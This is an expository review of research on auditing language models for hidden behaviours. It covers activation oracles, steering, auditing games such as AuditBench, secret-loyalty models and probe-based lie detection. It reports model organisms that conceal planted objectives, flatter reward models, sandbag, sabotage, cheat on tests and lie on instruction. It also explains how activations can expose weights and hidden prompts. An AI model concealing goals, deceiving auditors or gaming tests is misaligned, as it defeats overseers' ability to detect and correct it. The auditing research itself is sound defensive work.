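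Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, write the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to earlier layers, as

z = W_out·LN(h) + b

where LN is the final normalisation step and W_out is the output matrix. Early layers may encode information in a different form from the last one, which can make their results misleading. A variant called the tuned lens learns a linear correction for each layer.

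Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. To get the direction, the auditor could record one activation y⁺ where a user is plainly lying and another, y⁻, where the user is honest. Desai and colleagues then compute

v = (y⁺ − y⁻)/‖y⁺ − y⁻‖ and h′ = h + α·v

where α sets the strength. In tests on open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the models' answers to multiple-choice questions shifted steadily as α increased. The researchers warn that too large an α can make the text incoherent.

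Attribution estimates the effects of many possible changes at once. If m is the logit of "Sorry", then changing an activation from h to h′ changes m by approximately

∇m·(h′ − h)

where ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to h. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for every layer and token. If the interface does not return gradients, the auditor can change one vector at a time, but a 300-token conversation in an 80-layer model has 24,000 vectors to test.

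Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Translations of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this guess using attribution, which supported it because a feature for "ends in 91" from the earlier calculation outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

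### Activation oracles

Probes and steering require the auditor to choose a property beforehand and collect examples of it. An auditor could instead give an activation oracle the vectors from the locksmith's conversation and ask it, "Does the model think this user is lying?"

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Depending on the kind, the oracle had to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a statement was true), or predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it received.

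The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length.

Training an oracle this way requires the target model's weights, because each oracle starts as a copy of its target. The researchers then train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. Anthropic researchers ran the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5, the one closed model in the study. Training takes a modest amount of computing (90 hours on one H200 chip for Llama-3.3-70B), so a developer could train an oracle on its own server and let auditors query it. An oracle trained on the original model also worked on fine-tuned versions of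 it without further training.

An auditor without the weights might try to build the oracle from a different, open model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested a similar method across model families. On six kinds of factual question, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that read its own activations from layer 15 was right 30% to 83% of the time. A version of Ministral-8B trained to read the same Llama layer was right 0% to 20% of the time. Earlier studies had some success reading a different model's activations, so this may be possible, but an auditor could not rely on it.

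### Results on four auditing tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with something to hide:

- Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations.
- Other versions of Gemma adapted their replies to the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle again did better than the earlier methods that used activations.
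- A version of Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.
- Six models had learned to give bad advice on finance, extreme sports or medicine. The oracle read the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. An AI auditor that used its answers scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method. A score of 2 meant that the auditor had identified the subject of the bad advice.

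The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, a text-only method did better, in which the auditor began the user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model complete it.

These scores come from models with one narrow, planted secret, and the researchers caution that real training changes a model in more ways. The oracles were also often wrong, and their answers rarely indicated uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from Opus 4.6, rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10%. They asked one oracle about a reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks, and its answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

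### Are the answers only about the text?

An oracle might recover the conversation from the activations and answer as any reader of the conversation would. In the locksmith case, it could infer that the man was lying from his claims to two professions, even if the target had never represented him as a liar.

In a paper first released in 2025, Li and colleagues found that some popular tests could not rule this out. In one test, a model had to use activations alone to answer questions such as which currency a country uses. A model trained to read Llama-3.1-8B's activations was right 64% of the time on average, as was the ordinary Llama model when given the text and no activations. For Ministral-8B, accuracy was 68% with the text alone and 61% with the activations.

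They then trained target models on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, which the reader of the activations had not learned. On a version of the test with invented names and answers, the reader scored zero for all six types of fact, although the target had learned them. In the reverse test, only the reader had learned the facts, and it still gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of fact. Those answers came from the reader's own training or from guessing, since the target's activations did not contain the facts.

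Karvonen and colleagues built a version of this test in which the prompt contained only a person's name. Their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Together with the secret-word results, this suggests that oracles can recover some information that is absent from the text. But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned models open-ended questions about these people, the models were right over 80% of the time, so text-only access was much more effective for facts the models would state when asked.

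The auditor can compare the oracle's answers with those from a copy of its base model that is given the conversation but not the activations. Auditors can make a similar comparison for a model's reports about itself.

Natural language autoencoders partly avoid the problem because they don't take a question from the auditor, which could hint at an answer. One part turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Both parts start as copies of the target model, so training them also requires the weights or the developer's help. Anthropic has released the code and an interactive tool for several open models.

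An auditor who can change activations can also test a description of them. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between the two. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the description had captured something that influenced the model's choice of rhyme.

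### How much data the server must send

Activations take up far more space than text. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, such as Llama-3.1-70B, one token produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

The activations for a 1,500-token conversation take up 1.97 GB. Desai and colleagues note that this rises to about 5.9 GB if the server also records what the attention and MLP steps add at each layer. Without these additions, an auditor would receive as many bytes of activations as there are in the model's weights (about 140 GB) after about 107,000 tokens.

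The auditor can reduce this by choosing what to request. The table shows what it takes to study 5,000 300-token versions of the locksmith conversation. The download times assume 60 MB per second, the network speed at which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals.

| Request | Size | Download time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 80 layers, every token | 1.97 TB | About 9 hours |
| One layer, every token | 25 GB | About 7 minutes |
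| One layer, last token only | 82 MB | Under 2 seconds |
| One probe score per conversation | 10 KB | Negligible |

Summaries computed on the server, such as a probe's scores, use the fewest resources, but the auditor has to decide beforehand what to compute. If the auditor later suspects that the model is reacting to a user's tone, they could train a new probe on the full vectors, but if they kept only the old probe's scores, they would have to run all the conversations again. Sending a probe to the server also shows the developer what the auditor is looking for.

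### What activations reveal about the weights

An auditor who receives both the final hidden states and the logits can calculate the output matrix. Carlini and colleagues, who saw only outputs, could recover it only up to an unknown linear map. The hidden states remove that ambiguity. If the columns of H are the final states for many tokens, the columns of Q are the matching logits, and Q = W·H, then least squares gives

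W = Q·Hᵀ·(H·Hᵀ)⁻¹

This works if the states in H span the whole space. In the earlier toy model, the third token's logits were 3 for the state (2, 1) and −1 for the state (1, −2). If that token's row of W is (a, b), then 2a + b = 3 and a − 2b = −1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 1, which is the true row.

For a model of width 8,192, the auditor needs at least 8,192 token positions, or about 28 conversations of 300 tokens. Rounding makes the result slightly inexact, but extra positions reduce the error. If the interface returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of logits, the auditor recovers W except for an unknown vector added to every row, which does not affect the probabilities.

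With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the output matrix holds about 819 million numbers, just over 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model. But the same calculation works for any step that multiplies its input by a matrix, and most of a transformer's weights are in such matrices. NNsight gives users the inputs and outputs of every module. If a closed model's server did the same without limits, a user could reconstruct most of the weights one matrix at a time.

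A server that returns only the residual stream between layers reveals much less, because each layer contains nonlinear steps that this calculation cannot undo. The developer can protect the output matrix by withholding either the final states or the full logits. It would also have to restrict gradients, since the gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final hidden state is that token's row of W.

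### What activations reveal about prompts

Activations can also expose the text that produced them. Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a prompt from Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 15. Given the vectors for all tokens, this model reconstructed prompts with high fidelity. Using the reconstructed text, the ordinary Llama model answered the factual questions about as accurately as the trained reader did from the activations. Reconstruction from a single vector was less accurate but recovered enough text to answer some of the questions.

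An auditor who wrote the prompt learns nothing new by reconstructing it from the activations. But if a developer gives auditors the activations from real conversations and withholds the words to protect users' privacy, the auditors may still be able to reconstruct the text. Those activations therefore need the same protection as the conversations.

An interface can also expose the developer's hidden instructions, even if it returns no activations for the instructions themselves, because attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. As part of their training, activation oracles learn to answer questions about a model's instructions, sometimes from the activations for the user's message alone.

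### What limits cost the auditor

A developer may let the interface return activations from only some layers, to protect its weights or save bandwidth. The auditor may then miss a representation that appears only in the other layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its replies. A natural language autoencoder trained on activations from just before the model's middle layer described this motive. Others, trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them. An auditor with access to only the later layer could have found the model's odd behaviors without learning what caused them.

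The developer might also round each number in the activations to the nearest multiple of δ. If the errors are independent, rounding adds a typical error of δ/√12, or about 0.29δ, to a reading along a direction of length 1. If one byte per number covers the range from −8 to 8 in 256 steps, δ is 0.0625 and the typical error is 0.018, which would hardly affect a probe for a strong signal. But if the server has to cover a range 100 times as wide because a few numbers are very large, the error rises to 1.8 and could hide a faint signal. Using a separate scale for each coordinate would avoid most of this loss.

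Limits on download volume affect some methods much more than others. With an allowance of 1 GB a day, an auditor could download activations from all 80 layers for about 760 tokens, or from one layer for about 61,000. If a probe uses only the last token of each conversation, one day's allowance provides about 61,000 labelled examples from one layer. For a sparse autoencoder, 100 million tokens from one layer would take up 1.6 TB, which is more than four years of the allowance, so the auditor would need the developer to train it on the server.

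Sampling only some tokens saves data but can miss brief signals. In the blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared less often in these activations than in its written output. The replies were thousands of tokens long and the written suspicion took up only a small part of them, so the sample often missed it. Sampling is hard to avoid because the method writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. The researchers consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor could run a probe that needs little compute on every token to choose which ones to examine more closely, but the probe would find only the kinds of signal it was trained to detect.

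## Finding hidden behaviours with and without internals

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Researchers call a model trained this way a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in the lab. The organisers can let some auditors only chat with the model and give others its activations, weights or training data, then compare how often each group succeeds.

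Because the organisers know the right answer, these games can show how much an auditor misses without access to a model's internals, but their results conflict. In some games, auditors who could only query the model failed where others succeeded, but in the largest comparison, the most successful auditors did not look at activations.

### Training data or activations?

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game, in which four teams investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model through an interface, did not find it.

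The model had learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The preferences included adding chocolate to recipes and not telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide it. An auditor could notice the chocolate by asking for recipes, but it was hard to discover that the model was trying to please a reward model.

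The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. One team is also a very small sample. AI agents can play the same game many times, so researchers can use them to compare tools. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers found that both the interpretability tools and the search engine were key to winning.

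The interpretability tools in that study depended on the training data too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained on text without the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may have worked partly as an elaborate search for those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text only, to separate the two sources of information. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated the activations across the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases,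 such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

These successes may not have come from the activations alone. The natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, notes that the part that writes the descriptions is a full language model, so it can infer things that are not in the activation. This is a serious problem for an auditor who claims that the model was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe, though it hardly matters to one who only wants a lead.

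Training data alone was also enough when agents searched the right part of it. Agents that could search only the earliest training documents often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder did not help them further. Agents with the complete training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected misalignment to arise.

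So the activations could replace the training data in this game, but only with a tool that needed the target's weights to build. The tool made agents better at finding the motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on a much larger set of models and asked auditors to find behaviours instead of motives. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were broad, such as flattering every user. Others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

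The researchers taught each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either using only examples of replies that gave nothing away or also penalising confessions. They applied all four combinations of training to each of the 14 behaviours, which produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Most conditions added one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times with each tool on each model, or 896 times per tool.

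Three of the black-box tools changed the form of the input:

- With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there.
- With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own.
- With text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text that has no chat formatting.

Each of these tools also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

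| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The success rates are generous because an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

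The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Their average effect depended on how the researchers trained the target model.

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Examples only | 40.2% rose to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Examples only | About the same (roughly 34%) |
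| Documents | Penalties for confessing | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Penalties for confessing | 3.8 points lower |

Chance could account for a good part of the one clear gain, 6.7 points, because the 40.2% comes from 224 runs on 14 models. Black-box tools did far better on the models trained on documents, where scaffolded text completion succeeded in over 80% of runs. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may write another one when given raw text to continue. On the hardest models, which learned from demonstrations and from penalties, no tool of either type beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

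Some tools had large effects on single behaviours that the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific legislation. Among the versions trained on documents and examples, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

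AuditBench doesn't show that activations contain less information than text. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools returned results for 50 fixed prompts, and the agent couldn't apply them to its own conversations. The best black-box tools produced up to 100 new prompts per call, on a theme the agent could choose. Nobody tested a white-box tool with similar help generating prompts. An auditor with real activation access could run a scaffolded search and read the activations on whatever it found.

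### What the best black-box tools require

An auditor who can only use a commercial chat interface may not be able to use the three best tools, which are prefilling, text completion and user sampling. Sheshadri and colleagues describe only their default chat tools, which scored 35.5%, as similar to what most commercial interfaces offer. Prefilling requires an interface that accepts a reply the auditor has begun. Text completion requires the provider to run the model without the hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. User sampling requires an interface that lets the auditor end the input with the marker that opens a user's turn.

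Descriptions of access usually focus on what an interface returns. All three tools return only text, so they count as black-box, but their advantage over ordinary chat was much larger than any average gain from white-box tools. An auditor therefore needs to find out whether the provider permits prefilled replies and raw completion for the model under audit, and the audit report should state which of these the auditor used.

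### The tool-to-agent gap

In every AuditBench condition, the agent could see the model's ordinary replies, so adding a tool never took information away. When success fell, the cause was how the agent used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" to describe how a tool can produce good evidence about a hidden behaviour without helping an agent find it. They noticed the gap because they had also tested the tools without the agent, for example by having a judge who knew the hidden behaviour check whether a tool's output pointed to it.

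The agent never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill replies, it often chose openings the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixed much of this problem by generating many varied inputs automatically, which is why the same technique scored about 35% without the helper and over 50% with it.

Some tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its limited budget on these false leads. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. They were better at finding that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries), but worse at finding a model's strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60).

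In other cases, agents saw the evidence but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Judging whether evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. Agents also misread text evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

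A more capable auditor might close some of the gap. The AuditBench scores measure how well a particular agent did with particular tools, so a poor score for the logit lens is weak evidence about what an expert could learn from the same activations.

### Narrow secret loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) studied a behaviour that almost never appears in ordinary conversations, unlike the broad behaviours in AuditBench. Its models secretly favoured one politician. They encouraged users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit that politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

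In test conversations that met the condition, versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. When the conversation favoured a different politician, they showed it at most once in 100 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques: direct questions, two kinds of prefilled reply, raw text completion, and letting the model write the user's turns. They varied how much the auditor knew, and collected 30 replies for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

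| What the auditor knew | Detection rates for the five techniques on the three models |
| --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the situation that triggers the behaviour | 0% |
| The above except the situation, and the politician's identity | 0% to 17% |

The zeros are fairly reliable, since each model gave 150 replies at each level and a true average rate much above 2% would probably have produced at least one detection. Knowing the trigger didn't help. The trigger is a user whose views would benefit a particular politician, and an auditor who doesn't know which politician can't easily write a conversation with such a user.

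Petri did no better at the first three levels. It gave the altered models and the originals similar scores, and people who read the transcripts confirmed that the secret behaviour never appeared.

Confirming a correct suspicion was also difficult. When Petri was given both the politician's name and the trigger, the altered models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model gave replies that looked loyal in 70%. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The five simpler techniques had a detection rate of 18% for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor who tested only one name could easily have mistaken a general weakness for loyalty, or the reverse.

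Access to next-token probabilities would probably not have helped much on ordinary conversations, where the altered and original models' probabilities were almost the same (average KL divergence below 0.005). Training data was more useful. An AI monitor that read samples of it could pick out the suspicious examples, though less precisely as they became rarer. The study included no auditors with access to activations, so it does not show whether internals would have exposed the loyalty.

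### Why the results differ

Lamerton and Roger's auditors used versions of the techniques that did best in AuditBench, but found nothing until they knew the politician's name. This may be partly because they used ten handwritten prompts per technique, whereas the AuditBench agent could request a hundred at a time, repeatedly. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat in AuditBench either.

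The range of situations in which a behaviour appears probably matters more. A text-only auditor can recognise only what the model does during the audit, and flattery appears in almost any conversation. Overt misbehaviour is even easier to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit procedure on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, is at the other extreme, because the model's wrong answers look like those of a weaker model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models in an earlier game.

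That game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), also shows how much an auditor's prior knowledge can change a result. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the game ended, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the auditors would have won with these tools. The game had only ten models and one team of auditors, so it couldn't separate the value of the tools from the skill of the team. Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models calls for the same caution, because the prompt named the kinds of flaw to look for.

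The games also define success differently. An auditor wins the Marks game by explaining why the model behaves oddly, and wins AuditBench by describing what it does. Black-box tools unsurprisingly did well in AuditBench, because text is direct evidence of behaviour. In the Marks game, the model had learned to conceal its motive in its replies, so an auditor had more to gain from activations or training data.

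Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose answers to medical questions depended improperly on a patient's gender, age or race. An AI auditor with text-only access did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Across 163 models, the correlation between how often a model mentioned its bias and how well the auditor did was 0.79. All three white-box tools tested helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

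### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Auditing games are useful for real audits only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as accidental ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on examples of it. This can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they are.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often, and an auditor counting examples in relevant conversations would have seen little difference between them.

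The activations differed greatly. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating the replies of another model with the quirk, and 10.8% in models trained with the researchers' most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into one stage of the model's original training. No ranking of the training methods held across all the quirks, tools and base models, so a tool's score on one model organism is a poor guide to its score on another. The models had only about a billion parameters, and it is unclear whether larger ones would vary as much.

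The best results in that study generally came from comparing the altered model's activations with the original's. Outside auditors can rarely do this because they would need access to an earlier version of the commercial model, and even the developer may not have one that differs only in the behaviour under investigation.

These findings suggest that the usual games exaggerate what activations can reveal, but Wang and colleagues found some evidence for the opposite. Brief, narrow training can damage a model's other abilities, and when they re-examined Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. The damage can also hinder text-only auditors. One published set of models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. On the medical models the pattern was inconsistent.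 Those with a racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. There is not yet a simple way to correct the results of auditing games to predict how an audit of a real model would go.

Evidence from natural behaviours is limited and mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found that three activation-reading tools gave no help with natural behaviours, although each had worked in auditing games. Their test was to predict the effect of a prompt edit, which is different from finding a behaviour nobody has noticed, so the tools might still be useful for discovery. Descriptions of activations did lead researchers to the training data behind one natural fault, Claude's reply in Russian.

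The researchers could confirm that discovery because they had the data. According to the critique of natural language autoencoders, researchers can be certain about a hidden objective only when they planted it themselves. An outside auditor who finds signs of one in a commercial model's activations would have to test the idea by steering the model or searching its training data, and neither is possible through an interface that only returns activations.

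## How accuracy changes as more of the model is opened

An auditor who can't get activations may be able to get more transcripts or build a better detector instead. Auditing games mostly compare tools on a fixed budget, so they don't measure how well these substitutes make up for the missing activations. Goyal and colleagues jointly varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's probe, which represents compute.

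### Level curves

The procedure is for a researcher who has full access to the models and already knows the right answers. The researcher picks an audit task and a way to score it, trains a probe for every combination of the three resources, and tests each probe on new cases. The probe gains one block for each level of access. Earlier blocks stay fixed while the new one trains, so a probe with more access builds on what the probe with less access learned.

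A level curve connects combinations of access, number of transcripts and probe size that give the same score, as a contour line on a map connects points at the same height. If an auditor reaches an AUROC of 0.85 either with 100 transcripts and activations or with 1,000 transcripts and no activations, both combinations lie on the same curve, and the auditor could accept either. Where a curve runs parallel to the probe-size axis, a larger probe doesn't change the score.

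Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might get more from the same resources. The contour plots, however, are biased upward, because Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times and plotted the run that did best on the test set. A real auditor could not choose a run this way. For one text-only probe on Mistral, the average run scored 0.777 and the best 0.806. The gap is widest where runs vary most, so plotting the best run can change the shape of the curves as well as their height. The lie-detection scores below are averages over all 64 runs.

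### Fairness gaps and swapped responses

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups, such as the shares of men and women it approves for a loan. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, and the probe estimated each gap from 4 to 100 queries. The gap runs from 0 to 1, and access to internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. The small gain from internals makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs alone, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them.

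In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender whose model rejects an applicant could send the auditor the response for a similar applicant the model accepts. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they looked for a nearby input with the opposite prediction and about the same confidence.

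A probe given only the query and the prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of the amount of data or compute. Either prediction is plausible, and telling which one is real requires information about the model. Adding the logit raised the average score by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. Using more queries per model helped up to about 100 queries.

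How much access the auditor needs also depends on how careful the cheat is. In another version of the experiment, the researchers simply substituted the closest input that had the opposite prediction. The model was usually unsure about such inputs, so their logits were close to zero, and an auditor could detect the substitution almost perfectly from the logit alone.

The classifiers in both tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers. The explanations may well hold for larger models, but the sizes of the gains are a poor guide to how large they would be for an auditor of a language model.

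### Lies in four language models

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Here the model may lie, rather than the user as in the locksmith case. A user asks whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the system prompt asked for deception and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

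At the first level, the probe uses only the text of the question and the reply. The next level adds eight numbers that summarise the log-probabilities. Six further levels each add the hidden states of one layer, starting near the output. On average across different amounts of data, adding the first of these layers raised AUROC by 0.13, and adding each later one raised it by 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

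The table shows the results for the largest probe.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000, with log-probabilities | 100, with one layer | 3,000, with one layer | 3,000, with six layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
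| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On average, 100 transcripts with access to one layer gave slightly better results (0.92) than 3,000 without access to any (0.90). The number of transcripts needed to make up for the missing layer differed greatly between models. On Mistral, an auditor with log-probabilities needed about 1,000 transcripts to match 100 with a layer. On Gemma, the auditor needed all 3,000, and on Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 were not enough. More varied data might have helped, because by that point the extra transcripts only repeated statements the probe had already trained on.

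The jump at the first layer probably overstates what activations add for a competent auditor, because the text-only probe received little more than word counts, without word order. One of the lies described Bishkek as a type of traditional cuisine. Anyone who knows that Bishkek is a city could spot this, but a small probe working from word counts has little chance of doing so.

The probes with activations also had some extra information. Goyal and colleagues ran the models with the system prompt in place but didn't show its text to the probe, so the hidden states may contain traces of the instruction to deceive. A probe could then score well by detecting the instruction instead of the lie.

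The log-probability level was also limited, because the probe received only eight summary numbers. Log-probabilities for enough tokens determine the last layer up to a linear map, and the first hidden layer the probe received was one or two layers before the end of the network. An auditor who could see log-probabilities for thousands of tokens might therefore get much of the same gain without access to activations.

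The gains from deeper layers are small partly because of the order in which the probe received them. A score of 0.98 leaves little room to improve, and the study didn't test a middle layer by itself. Mistral, which had the most room to improve, gained another 0.01 to 0.02 from the layer 60% of the way through the network.

### Lies of a kind the probe has not seen

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie:

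- False denials of knowledge. A user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model says it doesn't, although it does.
- Wrong choices. The model picks a different answer to such a question from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
- False self-descriptions. The model claims, for example, to be selfish when it otherwise describes itself as supportive.

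With 3,000 transcripts and all six layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. Among the new kinds, the probes did best on false self-descriptions (0.81 on Llama and 0.79 on Gemma), where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. On wrong choices, they were close to chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), and had done slightly better with log-probabilities alone (0.57 and 0.56). When the probes had access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts slightly lowered their average score on new kinds of lie, though the effect varied by model and kind of lie.

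On false denials, the probe for Qwen scored 0.87. Its score fell to 0.62 when the researchers compared only replies that denied knowledge. Much of the higher score must have come from telling "I don't know" apart from "Yes".

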